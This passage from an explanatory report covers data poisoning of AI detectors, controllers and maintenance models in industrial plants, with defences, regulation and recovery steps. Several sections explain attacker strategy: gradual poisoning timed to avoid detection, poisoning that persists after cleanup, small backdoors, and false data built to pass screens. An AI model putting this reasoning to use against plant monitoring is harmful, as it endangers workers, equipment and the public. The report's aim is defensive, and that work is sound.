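The costs are not comparable, since one covers a company's revenue and another a national economy. They do indicate that the length of an outage and the number of dependent businesses can matter more than broken machinery. In the Polish case, CERT Polska concludes that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Multiplying the damage by the number of sites can therefore mislead if the estimate ignores what happens at each site.

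### Real incidents involving poisoned models

Investigators traced the damage in all five cases to tampering with controllers or safety equipment, or to attacks on ordinary computers. They attributed none of it to a corrupted AI model. Five cases are too few to establish how often poisoning happens, and the investigations also show that people can easily miss it.

At the small Polish plant, contractors were doing maintenance on the day of the attack, and the company first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information. Restoring the controllers to factory settings shortened the outage but deleted their logs, and the intruder had ruined the device they had entered through. Analysts needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack, even though it had visibly stopped a turbine. A detector that had become more tolerant without anyone noticing would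 have left much less evidence, and the refinery engineers who blamed a mechanical fault in 2017 would have had little reason to examine such a detector.

A well-known case outside industry is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the messages only repeated text that users had asked it to repeat, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned. Anyone could see that Tay's output was wrong, but a corrupted maintenance schedule may look reasonable.

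### Why a direct attack is usually easier

The most serious objection to treating poisoning as a major risk is that someone who can alter a plant's data can often reach its controllers too, and can then do harm at once. The Triton intruders, for example, had access to a historian server, from which a plant might draw its training data. Around 29 May 2017, they used that server and stolen administrator passwords to get into an engineering workstation, on their way to the safety controllers.

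Direct access is also getting easier. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), published in August, warns that intruders are using internet scanning services to find exposed or poorly protected controllers, and are getting into some of them through default or weak login settings. They use AI to write attack scripts and disguise these as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies think the activity is probably preparation for later disruption, and say that AI has greatly reduced the expertise and time it takes. The manufacturer matters because Siemens has the largest share of the world market for factory automation, 20% according to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020).

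Poisoning, by contrast, needs time. One attack in the water-treatment tests would have taken 32 weeks at one retraining a week. If the chance of discovery is $q$ per week, an intruder remains undiscovered for 32 weeks with probability

$$(1-q)^{32}$$

With an invented $q$ of 2%, this probability is 52%, so the poisoned attack has to do nearly twice as much harm as an immediate one to be worth the wait. With $q$ at 5%, the probability falls to 19% and the poisoned attack has to do about five times as much harm, which equals the entire gain in the invented example. Even these figures assume that the poisoning is certain to work eventually.

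Precise direct attacks are also slow. Cary and Cebul describe intruders who stayed in a target's network for up to seven months before attacking, because damaging a particular machine requires a detailed understanding of the process. The attack on the small Polish plant took only 11 days, but all it did was stop the controllers. An intruder who wants to burst a pipe has to know which pumps feed it, how much pressure it can take and which safety devices protect it. Poisoning a detector requires the same knowledge, plus time for the detector to retrain, so it is unlikely ever to be quicker.

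Cary and Cebul also point out that a destructive attack requires manipulating the process and keeping the defenders from responding in time. A poisoned detector helps only with the second. The intruder still has to falsify a sensor reading or send a command, and there are simpler ways to keep operators from responding, such as shutting down their screens or feeding them false values. The objection is convincing when the intruder wants a quick, visible disruption.

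### When poisoning could still be worthwhile

Some intruders want concealment more than speed. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, so that damage would look like poor reliability. Langner (2013), after three years of analysis, concluded that an earlier and stealthier part of Stuxnet would never have been discovered if a cruder version had not attracted attention. A state with similar aims today might face an AI detector and could use poisoning to get past it. The attack could then stay hidden for longer, and small daily losses could add up if the target is a year's production rather than a single explosion.

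Delay alone is a weaker reason, because ordinary malicious code can also wait, as Stuxnet did for 27 days at a time. But engineers can find such code by comparing the controller's program with a clean copy. That comparison does not work for a retrained detector, because the detector is supposed to differ from last month's version and nobody has a clean copy of what it should have learned from this month's readings.

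An intruder who expects to be thrown out has a further reason to poison a model, because the poisoning can survive the cleanup. Operators at the small Polish plant reset the damaged controllers and loaded backups of their programs, which is the right remedy for direct tampering. If the plant had also had a poisoned detector, these steps would not have fixed it. The detector would not let the intruder back in, but someone who found another way in could carry out the planned attack at once, without repeating months of preparation. A corrupted self-learning controller or maintenance assistant is worse because it can do harm even if the intruder never returns.

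In the Polish intrusion, recovery work began at about 7:30 in the morning, but the intruder was active in the network until about 10:10. If a plant had restored its models that early, or resumed retraining them on live readings, the models could have taken in false data while the operators believed the intrusion was over.

Limited access may be the most realistic motive for corrupting a model. Some intruders can reach the data but not the controllers, for example through a contractor or the company's business network, so they cannot attack the controllers directly. The US agencies recommend connecting historians through one-way gateways, which let readings out of the control network and let nothing back in. This blocks commands from outside, but if engineers train a model on the exported readings and then install it in the plant, they bring in any corruption the model learned from the data.

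Poisoning might also reach more sites. Factories that make the same product often have very different control systems, which Cary and Cebul call a natural barrier to repeating an attack. About 18,000 other locations used the kind of safety device that Triton attacked, but Triton would have needed changes to work at any of them. A supplier's corrupted model, by contrast, arrives at each customer ready to run. The harm may still not carry over, because a detector that has learned to ignore a tank-level fault at one plant may never encounter the same pattern at another. Broad faults, such as overly long inspection intervals, would be more likely to cause harm at other sites than precise ones.

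### How safety systems limit the harm

A corrupted model can give any advice or command, but the process has physical limits and usually several layers of protection. Honeywell (2017) illustrates the usual order in which these layers act when a value rises too far. First, an alarm prompts the operator to act. If the value keeps rising and reaches a fixed trip level, the safety instrumented system shuts the process down automatically. A mechanical device, such as a relief valve, acts last.

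AI systems mainly influence the controls and the alarms. A poisoned detector can remove a warning, and a badly designed controller can push the process towards the trip level. Neither can change that level if the safety system has its own sensors and a fixed program that does not learn. The high-level cut-off on the tank in the opening example is a system of this kind.

A trip reduces equipment damage but causes an outage. The Petro Rabigh refinery lost 10 days even though nothing broke. With a corrupted controller, the plant might trip again soon after each restart until someone realised the controller was the cause. In the formula, the safety system keeps $E$ near zero, while $t_s$ depends on how quickly engineers find the fault. Operators under pressure to produce may also be tempted to bypass a safety system that keeps stopping the plant.

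A safety system no longer protects a plant if the intruder corrupts it as well as the AI model. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), intruders used the Triton malware to try to disable a refinery's safety system by reprogramming its controllers, but the altered code failed a check and the system shut the process down safely. Cary and Cebul attribute the safe shutdown to a mistake in the malware and say the intruders could otherwise have caused physical damage. The Siemens devices under threat in 2026 include safety controllers. Such attacks can't reach a relief valve with no network connection, so mechanical protection is especially valuable in a plant that relies on AI.

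A cut-off can also lose its independence from the controller if the two share a sensor. If both take the tank level from the same falsified instrument, both will register the tank as nearly empty.

A safety system also does not respond to harm below its trip level, such as wasted energy, slightly impure product or a bearing that is wearing out early. Stuxnet shows how hard it can be to choose that level. Its code set a target speed of 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which the centrifuge rotors would fly apart, but 15 minutes at the programmed acceleration would have taken them from their usual 1,007 hertz to only about 1,324. Albright and colleagues note that this might still have exceeded a resonance at which the rotors break. If so, a limit set just under the bursting speed would not have helped. The centrifuges also had vibration sensors that could trigger the removal of the uranium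 gas, but it is unclear whether these saved any machines.

A maintenance model can weaken the protection without touching it. Safety valves may fail unnoticed, because they do nothing until an emergency, so engineers test them at intervals. Suppose that a valve has a 2% chance of failing in any year. With a test every year, a valve that fails stays broken for six months on average, so the chance that it is out of order when needed is about

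$$0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1\%$$

If a corrupted assistant's advice leads the plant to test only every three years, the average time a fault goes undetected rises to eighteen months. The chance that the last barrier fails when needed triples to about 3%. The trip level is unchanged and every sensor reads correctly, but a failure of the barrier will go unnoticed until the next test or emergency.

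## Preventing corruption, detecting it and restoring a plant

Safety equipment limits the harm a corrupted model can do but does not prevent the corruption. Operators can prevent it at several points between the sensor and the running model. An intruder needs only one unprotected point, so operators need to know which attacks each control misses.

### Controls from the sensor to the running model

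Hashes and digital signatures protect stored records. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and changing a single reading produces a different code. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an intruder who alters an old reading has to recompute every later entry. A signature on the latest hash then exposes the change. In the May 2025 information sheet *AI Data Security*, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and three allied agencies recommend a signed, append-only database for training data. Software should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, engineers should abort the run and audit the database.

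Signed records stop an intruder from secretly editing the historian or an exported file. They don't protect against a compromised sensor, because its readings are false before anyone signs them. If the historian signs the data on arrival, the signature also can't reveal tampering on the link from the PLC. Signing at the PLC protects that link, though older controllers may not be able to do it.

Detecting a false sensor reading requires another measurement. If a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, and water enters at 20 cubic metres an hour and leaves at 15, the level should rise by 0.5 metres an hour. If the level sensor shows a rise of 0.2 metres an hour, either that sensor or a flow meter is wrong. This check is arithmetic and isn't learned from data, so nobody can corrupt it through training. But if the flow meters can have a combined error of 0.5 cubic metres an hour, an intruder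 can shift the reported level by 0.05 metres an hour, or 1.2 metres a day, without the check detecting it.

A protected reference sensor catches such slow changes. It could be a second level gauge with its own wiring and storage, isolated from the plant network. Comparing the two gauges every day reveals any false offset larger than their combined error, however slowly it grew. This protects only the quantities that the plant measures twice, and few plants can afford to duplicate every sensor. Measurements with hard safety limits are a good place to start because, according to Shinohara and colleagues, unprotected records cannot guarantee that a plant stays within those limits. CISA and its partners also advise training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration readings and what operators see and hear.

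Engineers can review new data before each retraining. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires repeat data checks whenever continuous learning changes a model. Comparing new data with a fixed reference period can reveal gradual changes that a comparison with the previous week misses. If an intruder shifts the average level by 2% of its normal range each week and the reviewer investigates any change above 5%, the weekly comparison never reaches the limit, but the fixed comparison exceeds it in the third week. Genuine drift also accumulates, so the reviewer has to look for a physical cause, such as a new pump. The review can miss a backdoor that needs only a few hundred examples, because these barely change the averages.

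A delay before training gives staff more time to discover an intrusion. The FBI and its partners give similar advice to websites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker can make false edits just before a scheduled copy of the site. They recommend lengthening the time an attacker would have to keep control of the data. A plant could hold new readings for four weeks before training on them, so that if staff discover an intrusion within that time, the corrupted readings never reach the model. However, the detector would always be at least four weeks behind the process.

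Before installing a new version of a detector, engineers can test it on recordings from a period when they knew the plant was clean, with simulated attacks added. Nobody must be able to change these recordings from the plant network, or an intruder could corrupt the training and test data together. A detector that has learned to accept an overflow will fail the test if the recordings include a similar overflow. Engineers should check the result for each attack, because missing one more attack out of 36 lowers the overall detection rate by less than 3 percentage points. The test misses backdoors whose trigger is not in the recordings. It also becomes less relevant as the process drifts, so engineers have to add new data from protected sensors.

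ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. In a staged release, the new version first runs beside the old one with its output disconnected, then controls or advises one unit, and later the rest. Such a trial would expose the tank controller that Digge and colleagues' attack made unstable, but not a backdoor whose trigger does not appear during the trial. Gradual poisoning can go undetected if the old version is already corrupt, so engineers should also compare the new version with one from many months earlier.

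Ordinary software outside the model can block extreme commands, whatever the model has learned, by rejecting any set point, speed or rate of change beyond fixed limits that engineers have chosen. CISA and its partners also want points at which a person must intervene wherever AI updates control logic. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Fixed limits still allow harm within the permitted range, such as wasted energy. Eslami and Yu also showed that a series of small changes can get around a cap on each step.

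Most of these steps take place before a supplier delivers its model. ETSI requires operators to evaluate released models again before using them, which catches general faults but probably not a hidden trigger. The FBI and its partners suggest that buyers demand formal certification that a model is free of known compromised data, but this doesn't cover corruption the supplier hasn't discovered. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a signed record is a memory entry that lists its source, date and any earlier entries it drew on. Engineers can use this information to find and delete everything that came from a false document, although it doesn't guarantee that an entry is true.

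### Screening the training data

Software can also search for suspicious data and remove it. The FBI and its partners recommend doing this before every training run. Suppose an archive of 100,000 readings contains 1,000 false ones, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. It removes 900 false and 1,980 true readings, which reduces the false share from 1% to about 0.1%.

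Whether this is enough depends on the attack. A model that learns an average shifts only about a tenth as far as it would without the screen. For a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 250 documents were enough to create one, so an attacker who expects the screen could plant 2,500 and have about 250 left. Losing the 1,980 true readings can also cause false alarms, because a screen tends to flag rare events such as start-ups and storms, and a detector that never learns from these events will mistake them for faults or attacks when they happen again.

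An intruder can also design false data to pass the screen. Kravchik and colleagues' false readings raised no alarm in the detector they were poisoning, so a screen that works the same way would probably accept them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that language model training data can likewise pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Screening helps against careless file handling and crude attacks, but passing a screen is weak evidence that data are clean.

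The FBI and its partners offer a rule for telling drift from poisoning, but it could mislead plant operators. They consider slow changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and large effects. However, the attacks on water-treatment detectors were deliberately slow, and an abrupt change in a plant may only mean that someone replaced a pump. ETSI advises monitoring for both sudden and gradual changes. An independent measurement is better evidence of a change's cause than its speed is.

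The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned samples. This works against poisoning that shifts an average, but later experiments showed that it can fail against backdoors. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data made a backdoor appear.

### Robust training and certified defences

Robust training limits how much any part of the data can influence the model. Suppose a detector learns the normal level from eight weekly averages. Six are 50, and an intruder has raised the other two to 90. The mean of all eight is 60, but the median, the middle value, is still 50. The median would change only if the intruder raised at least half of the averages.

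However, a robust method can ignore genuine but uncommon conditions. If a plant really runs at 90 for two weeks in eight, the median does not reflect those weeks. Robust methods may also be less accurate and still be vulnerable to poisoning, as the robust covariance detector was in Ozbek and colleagues' tests.

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated amount of poisoning cannot change a particular decision. One way to get such a proof is to divide the training data among many models and let them vote. A plant could train 21 detectors from scratch, each on a different week's data. If an intruder falsifies one week's readings, only one detector changes.

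Suppose 17 detectors vote to raise an alarm and 4 vote against it. If $r$ detectors are corrupt, they can switch at most $r$ votes, and the alarm still goes off as long as

$$17 - r > 4 + r$$

This holds for up to six corrupted weeks, however the intruder chooses the false readings. The proof only guarantees that the decision is the same as it would have been with clean data, and that decision may still be wrong.

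The guarantee depends on how engineers divide the data. If software assigned individual readings to detectors at random, seven false readings could reach seven detectors and void the guarantee. At one reading per second, an intruder could do this in seven seconds, but with weekly blocks the intruder would have to be active in seven different weeks. The detectors must also not choose one another's training data. If their joint alarm decides which readings enter the archive, one poisoned week can affect later weeks.

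This guarantee requires 21 training runs, and each detector learns from only one week of operation. The detectors would probably miss more attacks or raise more false alarms than one detector trained on all the data. The defence suits brief intrusions better than long ones, because a gradual attack over many months could corrupt every detector. The FBI and its partners also recommend combining several models, but for the more general reason that poison may affect only some of them. The proof behind this guarantee does not apply if all the models learn from the same data.

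### Misleading the intruder's own model

An intruder may also train a model on intercepted commands and measurements to learn how a plant responds, then plan an attack that looks like normal operation. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026), Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues propose poisoning the data that such an intruder collects.

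They tested the idea on a simulated electric motor. The defender trains 30 neural networks to predict the motor's speed and calculates which small changes to the measurements would increase their errors most. The defender adds these changes to the signals the intruder can see, but only during the two seconds after the motor's target speed changes, when the signals reveal most about its behaviour. These changes reduced the accuracy of the intruder's separately trained networks more than random noise of the same strength did, and the difference grew with the size of the changes.

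Fernandes and colleagues intend the method for decoy systems that imitate a plant, because altered signals could disturb a real process. If a working plant stored the altered signals in its historian, they could also poison the plant's own models. The method therefore helps only if the intruder studies the decoy and believes it is real.

### Official guidance and the law

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. They recommend pushing data out of the plant network to the AI system, preferably through one-way transfers with an audited staging area. The AI system then needs no permanent access to the plant, so an intruder can't use it as a way in. However, a model trained on the exported data can still carry corruption back into the plant.

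The agencies want people to approve critical actions. If an AI system only gives advice, engineers can put its recommendations through the plant's usual process for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution with systems that control equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Operators should establish a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to restore a backup. They should also set a performance level below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Contracts with suppliers should specify when the operator can switch off AI features.

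The guidance gives the example of an imaginary AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. This omits an important risk, that a corrupted model could just as well rate a failing generator as healthy. The NSA (2025) summarises the guidance with a broader test, that AI should be used only when its benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

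*AI Data Security* also consists of recommendations. ETSI first published its standard in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and reissued it in December as European Standard EN 304 223. It contains requirements, including a tested recovery plan for AI systems, but a company must meet them only if a contract or law makes them compulsory. EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard in its catalogue entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

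Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but its requirements do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that suppliers of high-risk AI systems must take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning in service, they must also reduce the risk that its biased output affects its later input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how such feedback loops can change the data a model receives. A detector that selects its own training data is an example. Article 15 allows suppliers to use backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust.

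The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They will apply to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. Machinery will have its own AI requirements, due by the same day. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though suppliers and operators of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining changes a model's parameters but not necessarily its design, so some older systems could keep learning for years without having to meet Article 15.

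The rules may also exclude many attack detectors. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, while systems that monitor water pressure may. In the European Commission's guidelines, the examples for electricity grids classify AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk, but not AI that only monitors network traffic for attacks, or demand forecasting when other equipment handles safety. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* discusses these guidelines as a draft, so the examples could change. On this reading, the detector in the opening illustration might fall outside Article 15 if its supplier intended it only to catch intruders, even though poisoning it lets a tank overflow.

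### Restoring the plant after an intrusion

Recovery should follow a fixed order, because later steps depend on earlier ones:

1. **Isolate the model.** Engineers disconnect its output and stop retraining, since the intruder may still be altering data. They copy the model, its data and its logs before resetting anything, and warn other sites that use the same model.
2. **Run without it.** The plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to practise this beforehand, because people who rely on AI can lose their manual skills.
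3. **Date the first corruption.** Engineers look for the earliest false reading, not just the day when someone noticed the damage.
4. **Restore the model and data from before that date.** For an agent, this includes its memory.
5. **Retrain.** If the restored version is out of date, engineers train a new one from scratch on data they trust.
6. **Test it against protected measurements.** Agreement with the plant's ordinary records proves little if the intruder changed those too.
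7. **Return it in stages.** The model runs without influence at first, then gives advice, and regains control only at the end.

Restoring the software alone does not work, because the values the system learned from false data remain. In the earlier example, 41 false readings moved the detector's running average from 50 to 70.3. The detector raises an alarm at any reading more than 10 from that average, so if only the software is restored, it will raise an alarm at the true level of 50.

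| What engineers restore | What the detector does next |
|---|---|
| Software only | Accepts a false reading of 80 and raises alarms at true readings |
| Software and the old mean | Works until it retrains on the archive, when the same 41 readings move the mean back to 70.3 |
| Software and a clean archive | Keeps the mean of 70.3, rejects true readings and cannot learn from them |
| Software, the old mean and a clean archive | Accepts true readings and raises an alarm at 80 |

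If a maintenance model was corrupt for three months, engineers should also inspect the machines it rated as healthy during that time, and check the set points it recommended and any work orders it produced. The inspections give the new model accurate records to learn from.

To date the corruption, engineers can check network logs, which may show when the intruder first got in, and compare the historian with a protected sensor, which may reveal the first false reading. They can also test stored versions of the model. With 52 weekly copies, they can start in the middle and halve the range after each result. Six tests are enough to find the first faulty copy, provided all later copies are faulty too.

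In gradual poisoning, a detector can learn from false data for months before it accepts the planned attack, so a version that passes the test may already be corrupt. The first failure therefore gives only the latest possible date for the start of the corruption, and engineers have to search further back for the first false readings.

If plant staff can't find the date the corruption began, they have to choose between an old model and one that may be corrupt. Suppose they know only that it began in the past 20 weeks, with each week equally likely. A copy from 10 weeks ago has a 50% chance of being clean, and one from 19 weeks ago has a 95% chance. If the plant keeps copies for only eight weeks, its oldest copy has at best a 40% chance. Some intruders in earlier attacks stayed hidden for up to seven months, which is a good reason to keep offline copies for longer than that.

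Without a trustworthy copy, the plant has to collect new data under supervision. The small water-treatment testbed needed about three days of readings to train a detector, but a waterworks may need a full year to record every season. Fixed alarms and physical checks can protect the plant in the meantime. A method such as Secure DeePC may rebuild part of the old archive sooner if there are enough protected sensors and clean live readings.

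Statistics can guide the final stage. If the restored model gives 300 recommendations and experts find no harmful one, they can be about 95% confident that its rate of harmful advice is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would pass by chance only about 5% of the time:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

This assumes that the 300 cases are independent and resemble normal use. It says nothing about a backdoor whose trigger was absent.

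### Freezing a model or continuing to update it

An operator can avoid much of this risk by never updating the model. A frozen model can't learn from anything an intruder does after the model is installed, so the false readings in the opening illustration would still set off an alarm, even after the intruder's months of preparation. Freezing does not help if the original training data were corrupt, and it does not prevent evasion.

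A frozen model can't adapt to concept drift, which made most of the old thresholds useless in Shi and colleagues' water-treatment tests. The FBI and its partners treat drift as normal and advise regular updates. But more than half of the updates Shi and colleagues tried made detection worse, so their results are evidence against both automatic retraining on a fixed schedule and a permanent freeze.

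A simple calculation shows how to think about a compromise. Suppose drift adds $c$ to the weekly loss for every week since the last update, and each carefully reviewed update costs $R$. If the plant updates every $T$ weeks, the average weekly cost is

$$\frac{cT}{2} + \frac{R}{T}$$

which is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2R/c}$. With an invented review cost of 5,000 and a drift cost of 100, the best interval is 10 weeks. If drift costs four times as much, the interval falls to 5 weeks. Expensive reviews therefore favour fewer updates, and fast drift favours more.

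Updating less often also slows gradual poisoning. At one update every 10 weeks, an attack that needs 32 rounds would take more than six years instead of 32 weeks. The actual delay would be shorter, because the alarm threshold has to allow for 10 weeks of drift, which lets the intruder take larger steps without triggering an alarm.

Whether to freeze a model also depends on what it does. Freezing makes most sense for functions tied to fixed physical limits and for controllers of stable equipment. A detector in a changing process usually needs updates, but engineers can limit them to cases where tests show a benefit and protected sensors confirm that the process has changed. They can also run a frozen version beside the updated one. If their outputs increasingly diverge, something has changed since the frozen version was trained, and engineers can inspect the equipment to see whether the cause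 is drift or false data.
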